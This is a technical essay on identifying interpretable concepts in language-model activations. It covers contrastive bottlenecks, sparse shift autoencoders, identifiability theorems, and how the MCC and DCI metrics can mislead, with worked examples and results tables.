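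The sum-and-difference code, for instance, satisfies the condition for four pairs of classes. A male painter and a female accountant have codes (2, 0) and (2, 2), which differ only in the second coordinate. The code fails for male and female accountants, whose codes (3, 1) and (2, 2) differ in both coordinates, and for lawyers and painters. If training could skip those two pairs, the other four would still span both dimensions, and the entangled code would satisfy the condition.

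In the example, this protection depends on every pair of classes having a differentiating concept, which is more than the theorem assumes, and on the concepts taking only six combinations of values. A real encoder won't give all female accountants the same code. Their codes form a cloud, and among thousands of texts the minimum is likely to come from a pair at the edges of two clouds that happens to differ along only one axis.

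### Searching among five partners

Goyal and colleagues' implementation differs from the printed loss. For a text in class k, it samples five texts from class l and keeps the one whose code best fits the guessed shift. Every text therefore needs a good partner among five random candidates, whereas under the printed loss one good pair in the whole dataset is enough. This makes accidental pairs much less useful, but it also penalises the true concepts, because a text about a male lawyer has no partner in class C that differs by only one concept, however many candidates are sampled.

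The change seems to help in the income example. Suppose the six combinations are equally common and neighbouring values of each concept are one unit apart. The expected loss, averaged over the twelve ordered pairs of classes, is then about 0.18 for the true concepts and 0.46 for the same code rotated by 45 degrees. Goyal and colleagues use this layout of classes in their two-concept tests, which may help explain why the method separates the concepts well there.

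A different layout can reverse the preference. With one partner instead of five, which is the easiest case to calculate, the expected loss is the spread of the differences between codes, plus the squared distance between the guessed shift and the difference between the two class averages. A rotation doesn't change the spread, so the loss is lower for codes in which the class averages differ along single axes. In the three-class example, the off-axis parts contribute 2.00 for the true concepts and 1.65 for the code rotated by 45 degrees, so a one-partner search would choose the rotated code. The five-partner case lies somewhere between this one and a full search, and no theorem covers it.

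The scale of the code also matters when the loss can't reach zero. Halving all the codes and guesses divides the contrastive loss by four, and the predictor can compensate by doubling its weights. The comparisons above hold the scale fixed, but the objective doesn't enforce this.

Well-matched partners are hard to find in natural data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that images of different handwritten digits rarely match in everything else, such as style and stroke width. It therefore pairs all the examples that have one value of a concept with examples that have another, one to one, in the way that minimises the total distance between their embeddings. This makes better use of the data than five random draws, but it requires labels for the concept and assumes that nearby embeddings are similar in the other concepts. Goyal and colleagues have an easier task in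 one respect, since their partners need to match only in the concepts that affect the behaviour. For example, if the bottleneck discards information about a biography's length, a long biography can be a perfect partner for a short one.

### When one concept isn't enough

The one-concept assumption fails for some simple rules. Suppose a model answers requests with no warning signs, adds a caution if it detects exactly one of two signs, and refuses if it detects both. Changing an answer to a refusal requires adding both signs. Changing an answer to a caution requires adding only one, but either will do, so neither is necessary. Changing a caution to a refusal requires adding the missing sign, which varies between requests. So no pair of classes has a causal differentiating concept, even though the two signs fully determine the behaviour.

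The assumption can also fail when a rule joins concepts with "and". If a model approves a loan only for applicants with both a job and a clean credit record, some rejected applicants lack only the job and others only the clean record. Changing one concept is enough to get either group approved, but neither concept has to change for all rejected applicants. If the model's replies state what is missing, an analyst can solve this by putting the two groups in separate classes, each of which differs from the approved applicants by a single concept. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines the classes.

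Even if the assumption holds, two concepts that always change together leave no pair of texts that differs in only one of them.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify for a given dataset or model. They take the interpretable axes in their refusal study as a sign that it suits naturally occurring data. That is fairly weak support, because the objective pushes the classes to differ along single axes whether or not the assumption is true. With concept labels, an analyst could check the conditions directly, as in the table of income classes, but the method is meant for cases without them. Joshi and colleagues count this work among several recent attempts to find sufficient conditions for identifying concepts from natural variation. They regard it as an open practical question whether the conditions in any of these attempts hold where people use the methods.

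## Learning from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Pairs of texts that differ in exactly one relevant concept are hard to find. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) therefore learns from pairs that differ in several concepts at once, without information about which concepts changed in which pair. It can still separate the concepts if different pairs change different combinations of them. The SSAE is an autoencoder that reconstructs the difference between two activations instead of a single activation.

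### Reconstructing a difference

Let x and x̃ be the two texts of a pair, and let Δ = g(x̃) − g(x) be the difference between their activations. The SSAE consists of two equations:

δ̂ = R(Δ − b) + a

Δ̂ = Qδ̂ + b

R and Q are learned matrices, and a and b are learned constant vectors. The code δ̂ describes the change between the two texts. It has d entries, one for each concept that varies anywhere in the data, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands. The entries can be negative, since a concept can decrease as well as increase. Training minimises the average of ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² under a limit on sparsity:

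average number of non-zero entries in δ̂ ≤ β.

The theory sets β to the average number of concepts that change in a pair and leaves out the constants a and b. It makes four assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts, g(x) = Wz.
- The columns of W that belong to the varying concepts are linearly independent, so different changes in these concepts produce different values of Δ.
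- The changes in the data span all d dimensions.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

The result depends heavily on the linearity assumption. Experiments support this assumption for many individual concepts, but it rules out in advance the nonlinear remixing that defeats an ordinary autoencoder.

### Linear recovery from reconstruction

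The first proposition is that reconstruction without the sparsity limit already recovers δ, the true changes in the varying concepts, up to an invertible linear map. The matrix W_V contains the columns of W for those concepts.

1. Because the encoding is linear, Δ = Wz̃ − Wz = W_V δ. Any concept with the same value in both texts cancels out.
2. A decoder Q = W_V, with an encoder that undoes it, reconstructs every difference perfectly. Every optimal solution must therefore do so too, which means QRW_V δ = W_V δ for every change in the data.
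3. The changes span d dimensions, so QRW_V = W_V. This is possible only if the d × d matrix M = RW_V is invertible.
4. The code is therefore δ̂ = Mδ, and the decoder is Q = W_V M⁻¹.

The cancellation in step 1 is an advantage over reconstructing single activations. If both texts in every pair have the same length, length can't take up space in the code, however much of the activations' variance it explains. But the guarantee covers only changes, because training never involves the concepts that stay fixed in every pair. R may therefore mix those concepts into its output when applied to a single activation.

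### How the sparsity limit removes the mixing

Suppose the varying concepts are a person's seniority and the formality of the prose. A third of the pairs change only seniority, a third only formality, and a third both. The table compares the true changes with two mixed codes. The sum-and-difference code uses the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The other code keeps seniority but replaces formality with the sum of the two.

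| What changes | True change | Sum and difference | Seniority and sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Formality | (0, 3) | (3, −3) | (0, 3) |
| Both | (2, 3) | (5, −1) | (2, 5) |
| Average non-zero entries | 1.33 | 2 | 1.67 |

With β = 1.33, only the true code and its reordered or rescaled versions satisfy the limit. The analyst has to get β right, however, because a limit of 1.7 would also admit the code in the last column, and a limit of 1.2 would exclude the true code.

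The second proposition proves this for any number of concepts, using an argument that Lachapelle and colleagues developed for sparse predictor weights. Since M is invertible, we can order the learned dimensions so that dimension j contains concept j, possibly along with others. Dimension j is then non-zero whenever concept j changes, apart from exact cancellations, which have probability zero if the changes vary continuously. The true changes already reach the limit, so dimension j must be zero whenever concept j stays the same. Dimension j therefore contains only concept j, because if it also contained another concept k, it would be non-zero in the pairs that change k but not j, and the fourth assumption guarantees that such pairs exist.

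With two concepts, the fourth assumption requires some pairs that change only seniority and some that change only formality, although nobody has to know which pairs these are. With three concepts, single-concept pairs are no longer necessary. If every pair changes exactly two of the three concepts, the true code has two non-zero entries per pair. Replacing the first concept with the sum of the first two raises the average number of non-zero entries to 2.33, because the sum changes in every pair.

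### Concepts that change together

If every pair changes both seniority and formality, the true code always has two non-zero entries, the most a code of length two can have. The sum-and-difference code therefore also satisfies the limit, as does every other invertible mixture. The SSAE recovers the two concepts as a block but can't separate them. If the two changes also have a fixed ratio, the differences lie on a single line, and even linear recovery fails.

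In an intermediate case, half the pairs change both concepts and the other half change only seniority. The code (seniority + formality, formality) is then exactly as sparse as the true one. Its second dimension measures formality alone, but the decoder's direction for that dimension, the second column of W_V M⁻¹, raises formality by one unit and lowers seniority by one. So a learned dimension can measure a single concept even when its decoder direction also changes another.

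The continuity condition matters too. Suppose each concept can change by only one unit, as with a binary gender variable. When both concepts change, the sum-and-difference code turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), which has one non-zero entry instead of two. If more than half of the pairs change both concepts, this mixed code is sparser than the true one, so the sparsity limit favours it.

The SSAE paper suggests that even randomly paired texts could serve as data. That seems optimistic for continuous concepts. Two random biographies almost never have exactly the same formality, for example, so nearly every continuous concept would differ in nearly every pair.

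### Agreement between runs on Llama

The main experiments used the last token's final-layer activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The developers built five datasets of word or phrase pairs and took a sixth from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people are prone to answer wrongly. Each TruthfulQA pair contains the same question twice, once with a wrong answer and once with the correct one. The baseline was an affine autoencoder with the same architecture but no sparsity limit. In a harder version of the test, the developers first multiplied all activations by a dense invertible matrix to entangle the concepts further.

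The true concept values are unknown for Llama, so the MCC here measures how well the decoders of different runs agree.

| What varies | Concepts, total (most per pair) | SSAE | Affine | SSAE, extra mixing | Affine, extra mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 1 (1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 1 (1) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gender and language | 2 (2) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
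| English to French or German | 2 (1) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Colour, shape and object | 135 (3) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| False to true answer | 1 (1) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The SSAE is clearly more stable, but the comparison is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. In three of the datasets only one concept varies, so the code is a single number and linear recovery is the same as recovery up to scale. The affine baseline's lower scores on those datasets must therefore have another cause, such as incomplete training. The developers also chose the learning rate and β based on the agreement between runs, which is the quantity in the table.

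The largest dataset breaks the theorem's assumption that concepts have linearly independent directions. It consists of phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with ten possible values for each attribute, and every contrast between two values counts as a concept. That gives 45 concepts per attribute and 135 in all. But if each colour adds its own vector to the activation, the differences between ten colours span only nine dimensions, so the 45 colour contrasts can't have linearly independent directions, and the theorem doesn't explain the 0.91.

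In synthetic data, the true changes are known. The SSAE's MCC with them was 0.999 for three concepts (up to two changed in a pair), 0.999 for four (up to three changed) and 0.993 for ten (up to seven changed). The affine autoencoder's was 0.873, 0.835 and 0.769, respectively. This is the best evidence for the second proposition, because the data were designed to satisfy its assumptions.

A comparison with ordinary SAEs on Pythia activations was much closer. On the French and German pairs, the SSAE had an MCC of 0.71, while three kinds of SAE scored between 0.52 and 0.55 and a fourth scored 0.70. On pairs about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the SSAE scored 0.43, the lowest of all the autoencoders, while a supervised linear probe scored 0.98. The probe also did better on refusals, scoring 0.57 to the SSAE's 0.48. An auditor would care about behaviours like refusal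 and sycophancy, so these results are a reason for caution.

### Steering, and codes that are too wide

Each column of the decoder is a candidate steering vector, a direction that an analyst can add to an activation to change one concept. Linear recovery doesn't guarantee that each column changes only one concept. With the sum-and-difference code, for example, the first column of W_V M⁻¹ raises seniority and formality by half a unit each.

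To test the SSAE's vectors, the developers took new pairs that differed in a single concept, added that concept's vector to the first activation and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the second activation. The SSAE's vectors generally gave higher similarities than the affine autoencoder's. They also transferred to new material. For example, a vector for changing English to French, learned from words for household objects, worked on words for professions.

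The developers also published samples of text that Gemma-2-2B generated while steered with a vector learned from biographies. One prompt began "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to". Without steering, all three continuations referred to the physicist as "he". At a strength of 2, all three used "she" or "her". At a strength of 5, one used "he" again and another switched to Japanese. These are illustrations, with three samples at each strength, and they don't show whether the vector also changed other properties of the text.

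In practice an analyst doesn't know how many concepts vary, and may give the code too many dimensions. Doing so lowered the MCC from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four small word-pair datasets, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. But the steering vectors from the wider codes had higher cosine similarities on all datasets. The developers consider it unclear whether the lower MCC reflects more entanglement. Spare dimensions might instead be fitting noise differently in every run, which would lower the average agreement even if the dimensions for the real concepts stayed the same. Either way, the stability in the main table depends on knowing the number of varying concepts, which the analyst would normally have to guess.

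### What the pairs contribute

The SSAE shows that an autoencoder trained with a squared reconstruction error can identify individual concepts. The guarantee of identification comes from linear encoding, which limits the possible mixtures to linear ones, and from pairs with varied changes, which make every remaining mixture less sparse than the true concepts. Asking whether reconstruction or contrastive learning identifies concepts is therefore not very informative unless one also says what varies in the data and what stays fixed.

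Like an ordinary SAE, the SSAE uses no behaviour classes, so it may also recover concepts that have no effect on the model's answer.

### Datasets selected for a concept

Comparisons between whole datasets can replace comparisons between paired texts. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start with an unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones, for example all images of objects and only the images of dark red objects. They define a concept as a linear function of a latent vector, which an unknown nonlinear function turns into the data. The nonlinear function must be injective (different latent vectors give different data) and differentiable. The filtering selects examples whose concept value plus Gaussian noise equals a target, so it is imprecise.

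The proof compares each filtered dataset with the unfiltered one. Let s be seniority and f formality, and let the noise have variance one. Filtering for a seniority near 1 multiplies the density of each biography by a factor whose logarithm is −½s² + s, plus a constant. Three filtered datasets give

- −½s² + s, for seniority near 1;
- −½f² + f, for formality near 1;
- −½s² − ½f² + 3s + 2f, for seniority near 3 and formality near 2.

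The first expression shows how far a person's seniority is from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1. Adding the first two expressions and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves −2s − f, which gives the direction. If the third dataset had the same targets as the first two, everything would cancel and the direction would remain unknown.

In general, Rajendran and colleagues recover the value of each of n concepts up to order, scale and shift. This takes n + 1 filtered datasets with sufficiently varied targets, plus an unfiltered dataset, which can have any distribution. The number of datasets doesn't depend on the size of the latent space. Five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions need about seven datasets, whereas methods that recover the whole space typically need about 1,000. The algorithm doesn't require information about which concepts each filter selects for, but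 whoever collects the filtered data usually has a concept in mind.

In simulations, a network whose last layer had the form of the expressions above learned to tell each filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. With nonlinear mixing, the MCC was 0.96 for two concepts, 0.92 for three and 0.87 for four. Rajendran and colleagues also steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers, using differences between the activations for true and false answers. They gave more weight to training examples that resembled the current question. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an unweighted average of the differences. This doesn't test the theorem, because it involves only one concept and assumes that the model already encodes truth linearly.

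### Differences between classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the Gaussian filter and assume nothing about the shape of the distributions except that they are smooth and have positive density. Their data come in labelled classes, such as sharks and turtles, and a binary matrix records which concepts depend on which classes. Sharks and turtles are both associated with the ocean, for example, but only turtles have shells. The concepts must be independent of each other within each class, and the learned model must use no more connections between classes and concepts than the true one.

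Their first theorem compares two classes at a time. The concepts that belong to one class but not to the other become separate from all the concepts of the other class. This holds even if different concepts elsewhere in the data are impossible to separate. The second theorem adds a condition called structural diversity, under which every class-dependent concept is identifiable up to order and an invertible function of its own. Concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, form a block. One of the paper's examples has three concepts and four classes:

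| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Concept 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Concept 3 | yes | no | yes | no |

Each of the three concepts is identifiable because some class lacks it but has the other two. Class 3 lacks only concept 1, class 1 lacks only concept 2, and class 4 lacks only concept 3. This condition fails for dog breeds that all share the features "barks" and "furry", since no breed has one without the other.

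On synthetic data, the MCC was higher when the class–concept structure met the conditions than when it didn't. On real images of clothes, the learned dimensions for pullovers appeared to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, but there are no true values to check this against. Zheng and colleagues also report that some concepts in photographs of faces stayed entangled across classes.

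### The same condition in three settings

All three results require that, for any two concepts, the data contain a comparison that involves the first but not the second. For the SSAE, this comparison is a pair of texts that differ in the first concept but not the second. Rajendran and colleagues require a filter that selects for the first but not the second, and Zheng and colleagues require a class that has the first but not the second.

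| | Data | From concepts to data | Main further assumptions | Recovery of each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAE | Pairs with unknown changes | Linear | Continuous changes, known average sparsity | Its changes, up to order and scale |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Filtered and unfiltered datasets | Nonlinear, injective | Gaussian selection noise, varied targets | Up to order, scale and shift |
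| Zheng and colleagues | Labelled classes | Nonlinear, smoothly invertible | Independence within classes, few connections | Up to order and its own invertible function |

There must be enough comparisons in total, and they must also have the right pattern. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a wide range of identifiability results in terms of the log ratios between concept distributions under different observed attributes, and notes that many of these results need the ratios to vary in enough independent ways. In its running example, meeting this condition recovers the concepts only up to an affine transformation.

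Comparing the four income classes would not fully separate the concepts, because none of the classes depends on gender alone. The theorem of Zheng and colleagues doesn't allow discrete concepts like the ones here. Going by the pattern alone, though, comparing male accountants with lawyers would still yield a gender variable free of occupation level, while the learned occupation variable could contain gender.

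## How the objectives compare when the true concepts are known

Checking whether a code recovers the true concepts requires data where those concepts are known. Goyal and colleagues used synthetic data generated from concepts they had chosen, and real biographies labelled with gender and occupation. They compared reconstruction, reconstruction with prediction, and their constrained contrastive objective on both kinds of data. They report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and the three DCI scores, which are harder to interpret than they look.

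### The mean correlation coefficient

The MCC pairs each concept with one learned dimension and averages the strengths of the correlations. For d concepts and a code with d dimensions,

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|,

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Correlation ignores scale and shift, and the absolute value ignores sign, so a code identified up to permutation and scaling has an MCC of 1.

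Even a code that fully mixes two concepts can have an MCC of 0.71, well above 0. If two uncorrelated concepts with equal variance are rotated by an angle θ, each learned dimension correlates with one concept at cos θ and with the other at sin θ, ignoring signs. The MCC is the larger of the two, so it reaches its minimum of 0.71 at 45 degrees. An MCC of 0.76 corresponds to a rotation of 40.5 degrees, where each dimension takes 58% of its variance from one concept and 42% from the other. The average MCC over random rotations is 0.90.

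Mixtures other than rotations can score lower. The code (z₁, 0.85·z₁ + 0.52·z₂) also has an MCC of 0.76, because its first dimension matches z₁ exactly and its second is mostly a copy of the first. As the second dimension becomes a closer copy of the first, the MCC approaches 0.5. With three concepts, even a pure rotation can lower the score to 0.67.

The MCC can also be too strict. If a code represents three equally common occupation levels as 1, 8 and 27 instead of 1, 2 and 3, it still reflects occupation and no other concept, but the correlation is only 0.97. A version based on ranks avoids this penalty.

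### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

To compute the DCI scores, a researcher trains a model to predict each concept from the code and records how much each prediction relies on each dimension of the code. Let R_ij be the importance of dimension i for predicting concept j.

- **Disentanglement (D)** looks at one dimension at a time. It turns the importances of dimension i into shares p that add up to one, and computes D_i = 1 − H(p)/log d, where H is the entropy. D_i is 1 if the dimension matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each dimension by its total importance.
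- **Completeness (C)** does the same for one concept at a time. It is high if a single dimension carries the concept.
- **Informativeness (I)** measures how well the whole code predicts the concepts, however they are mixed.

D and C can differ, for example when an SAE has separate features for "male" and "female". Each feature represents only gender, so D is high, but gender is spread over two features, so C is lower.

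The table gives the scores for two rotated concepts, using shares of variance as importances. Here C equals D, and I is 1 in every row because a rotation loses no information.

| Rotation | Shares of the two concepts | MCC | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 : 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 93 : 7 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 30° | 75 : 25 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 40° | 59 : 41 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 45° | 50 : 50 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

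D falls much faster than the MCC as concepts mix. A random rotation has an average D of about 0.44, and a D of 0.86 requires shares of about 98 to 2. D is therefore more useful for telling separated concepts from mixed ones, although its score depends on which predictor the researcher trains and how that predictor measures importance.

### When the scores mislead

The MCC is the usual metric in this field. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, and found that 25 relied on the MCC, nine on R² (the share of explained variance) and two on DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) also uses the MCC to measure recovery of single variables, and uses R² for recovery of a subspace.

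To test the scores, Joshi and colleagues built codes by formula rather than by training, so they knew exactly how each code related to the concepts and could attribute any wrong score to the metric. They found four situations in which scores mislead.

Correlation between the concepts can raise a code's MCC even when the code mixes them just as much. By the formula of Joshi and colleagues, the code (z₁ + 0.5·z₂, 0.5·z₁ + z₂) has an MCC of 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated, 0.94 when their correlation is 0.5 and 0.99 when it is 0.9. The MCC rises because any mixture of two concepts that nearly coincide resembles both.

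They state that the MCC of a mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation approaches either extreme, which is true of most mixtures. The sum-and-difference code is an exception because its second dimension cancels what the concepts share. Its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.68 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.60 at 0.9. So correlation can distort the MCC in either direction, and the amount depends on the mixture, which the analyst doesn't know.

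D has the opposite problem and can fall below 1 even for a perfect code. If one concept is an exact function of another, such as its cube, a flexible predictor can use either dimension to predict either concept, which lowers D.

If a code contains one of ten independent concepts and nothing else, its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1, because the score covers only matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) also tend to 1 as the data grow. No dimension of the code has any importance for the missing concepts, so they drop out of the weighted averages. Only informativeness measures the loss, so D should always be reported with it.

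When codes had more dimensions than concepts, D could be too high and the MCC too low. For codes that mixed five concepts linearly, D rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of dimensions went from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts. For codes in which several dimensions had to be combined to read one concept, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65 over a similar range, although every concept remained fully recoverable.

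When there are few samples, even random numbers can have a high MCC, because they correlate with the concepts by chance and the MCC is based on the strongest of these correlations. For a random code with m dimensions and n samples, the expected score is at least roughly √(2 log m / n). In one test with half as many dimensions as samples, noise had an MCC of 0.83.

Joshi and colleagues recommend distrusting the MCC whenever m/n exceeds 0.1. That rule seems too simple, because their own formula depends on log m rather than m. At the same m/n of 0.5, the formula gives a floor of 0.48 for 10 dimensions and 20 samples, but only 0.08 for 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples. Their other recommendation, to report the score of a random code of the same size, works in both cases.

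They consider all three measures reliable when the concepts are independent and the code has as many dimensions as there are concepts. For correlated concepts they prefer R², but it doesn't help here because it is the same for a separated code and any linear mixture of that code. Their analysis also leaves out discrete concepts such as gender.

### Synthetic concepts

The experiments of Goyal and colleagues avoid two of these problems. Their codes have exactly as many dimensions as there are concepts, and their test sets contain about 3,000 examples, for which the noise floor of the MCC is roughly 0.02. The figures here come from the version they submitted for review. The published version, in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, is the better source for exact values.

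For the synthetic data, they drew 20,000 examples of two or three normally distributed concepts and assigned behaviour classes in such a way that each concept differentiates some pair of classes. With two concepts, the four classes have the layout of the income example. A mixing function then turned the concepts into six to nine observed variables:

- Linear mixing produced weighted sums, such as 3z₁ − 2z₂.
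- Sparse nonlinear mixing made each observed variable a function of one concept, such as 6·sin(z₁).
- Dense nonlinear mixing included products of concepts, such as z₁²z₂.

A variational autoencoder trained on these variables replaced the language model and supplied the activations. Each method then learned a bottleneck on top of the autoencoder. The table entries are MCC / D.

| Concepts | Mixing | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and prediction | Constrained contrastive |
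|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.21 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.81 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, dense | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.77 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.23 | 0.94 / 0.99 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, dense | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

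Two baseline results have an MCC of 0.76, one with a D of 0.30 and the other with a D of 0.02. A rotation of about 40 degrees would produce the second pair of scores, so that code is almost as mixed as possible. On MCC alone, the last row would look like a near tie, 0.86 against 0.89. The constrained method's MCCs of 0.91 and 0.92 for two concepts are also barely above the average of 0.90 for random rotations. The difference is clear in D, which is at least 0.89 for the constrained method in every setting and at most 0.54 for the baselines.

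Informativeness was 1.0 in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception, at 0.87, was reconstruction with prediction for three linearly mixed concepts. The scores are high because the observed variables depend only on the concepts, so a code that reconstructs them has no irrelevant information to keep. The synthetic data therefore test whether an objective separates the concepts, but not whether it selects the right ones.

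The prediction term didn't reliably help with separation either. It lowered D in three of the six settings and raised it appreciably in only one. The theory leads us to expect this, since prediction through a bottleneck identifies the concepts up to an affine map at best. Even that guarantee doesn't apply here, because each example belongs to its class with certainty.

The success of the constrained method is harder to attribute to its theorem, because the data break one of the theorem's two assumptions. The two-concept classes satisfy the one-concept assumption by design, but the income layout can't be log-linear when the concepts are continuous. In a log-linear model, the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between their weight vectors. Class A (high-income occupations) meets both class B and class C along a line of constant occupation level, so w_A − w_B and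 w_A − w_C both point along the occupation axis. Then w_B − w_C must also point along that axis, but B and C differ only in gender, so it would have to point along the gender axis instead. The method's success despite this is encouraging for its robustness, but the experiment doesn't directly check the proof.

### Biographies with simulated behaviour

The other experiment used 20,000 biographies from BiasBios, a dataset labelled for gender and occupation. Goyal and colleagues sorted the occupations into three income levels by men's median salary in US labour statistics. They collected real activations by running the biographies through three language models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, they simulated the models' answers to whether each person earns six figures. They computed a probability of "yes" from the gender and occupation labels and clustered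 it into the four classes.

| Model | Objective | MCC | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| | Constrained contrastive | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| | Constrained contrastive | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
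| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| | Constrained contrastive | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction mostly loses the concepts in the biographies, whereas on the synthetic data it kept them but mixed them together. A biography contains far more than gender and occupation, and two dimensions can't hold it all. For Llama, the MCC of 0.06 is close to the noise floor. The informativeness of 0.49 is also weak if the score is an average accuracy, since guessing would reach about 0.42 with two equally common genders and three equally common occupation levels.

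Adding prediction recovers much of the relevant information. For Llama, informativeness rises from 0.49 to 0.84, but D rises only from 0.00 to 0.05. The theory predicts this pattern, because the behaviour classes determine what information the encoder keeps, but nothing determines which axes it uses. With the constraint, D rises to 0.86.

More surprisingly, the constraint also raises informativeness, from 0.84 to 0.98. One possible reason is that the prediction baseline learns something like the collapsed code that deterministic labels favour, which drops gender for lawyers and painters. If the six combinations are equally common, a classifier can read gender from the code for a third of the people and must guess for the rest, so it is right two-thirds of the time. Averaged with perfect accuracy for occupation level, this gives 0.83, close to the three baselines' scores of 0.85, 0.83 and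 0.84. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the combinations in BiasBios may not be equally common and informativeness may not be the same as accuracy. Another possible reason is that the reconstruction term competes to use the same two dimensions for other information.

It is less clear why the constrained method recovers the gender of lawyers and painters, since its losses don't require it to. The true concepts had an expected contrastive loss of about 0.18 under the simplified conditions used earlier to compare codes in a search among five partners. A code that gives every lawyer and painter a neutral gender, halfway between the other two values, has a loss of about 0.17 and predicts the classes at least as well. Perhaps it is simpler for an encoder to extract gender from all biographies than to ignore it in some. The choice of settings may also have contributed, because Goyal and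 colleagues picked the encoder's size by its disentanglement score.

The MCCs of the constrained method, 0.79 to 0.85, are lower than its other scores would suggest. Because gender takes only two values and occupation level only three, any spread of the codes within a group lowers the correlation, as does uneven spacing between the occupation levels. Correlation between gender and income level in the biographies would also affect the MCC. D and C are better measures here, and the constrained method scores much better on both for all three models.

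### Sparse autoencoders on the same task

Goyal and colleagues also tested published SAEs from Llama Scope, which were trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used two SAEs for each of the model's 32 layers, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. Since an SAE has no short code to score, they scored several selections of its features. For each selection, the table shows the layer with the best D.

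| Features scored | D, 32,000 features | I, 32,000 features | D, 128,000 features | I, 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| The two most predictive of the behaviour class | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| The most predictive one for each concept | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The complete dictionaries contain nearly all the information about gender and occupation level. Picking two features by how well they predict the class loses most of it, and for the smaller SAEs the average D across layers is only 0.08. When Goyal and colleagues added features until informativeness reached 0.95, the best D was 0.46. Selecting one feature per concept uses the true labels and is meant as an upper bound. Its best D, 0.76, is still below the constrained method's 0.86.

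The comparison mostly disadvantages the SAEs. Goyal and colleagues trained the constrained encoder on biographies from the same dataset, with the behaviour class of each one. The SAEs learned to reconstruct activations on general text and, as Goyal and colleagues point out, had no information about the classes. Using only two SAE features is also a handicap. An SAE typically represents a concept by features that are either on or off, and a single such feature can mark "high income" but can't distinguish three levels. Two features are therefore too few for the task, even if each has a clear meaning, and this alone could account for much of the low informativeness. However, the SAE results come from the best of 32 layers, while the constrained encoder used only the last, which favours the SAEs.

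The complete dictionaries each have far more features than there are concepts, and Joshi and colleagues found that D can be too high for mixed codes in this situation. A D of 0.68 for 32,000 features therefore can't be compared directly with a D of 0.86 for two dimensions.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that single SAE features do badly mainly because of splitting rather than mixing. The researchers generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each one's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations for about 380,000 of these sentences. On 1,007 test sentences, every kind of SAE had high D and I but low C. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten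 features.

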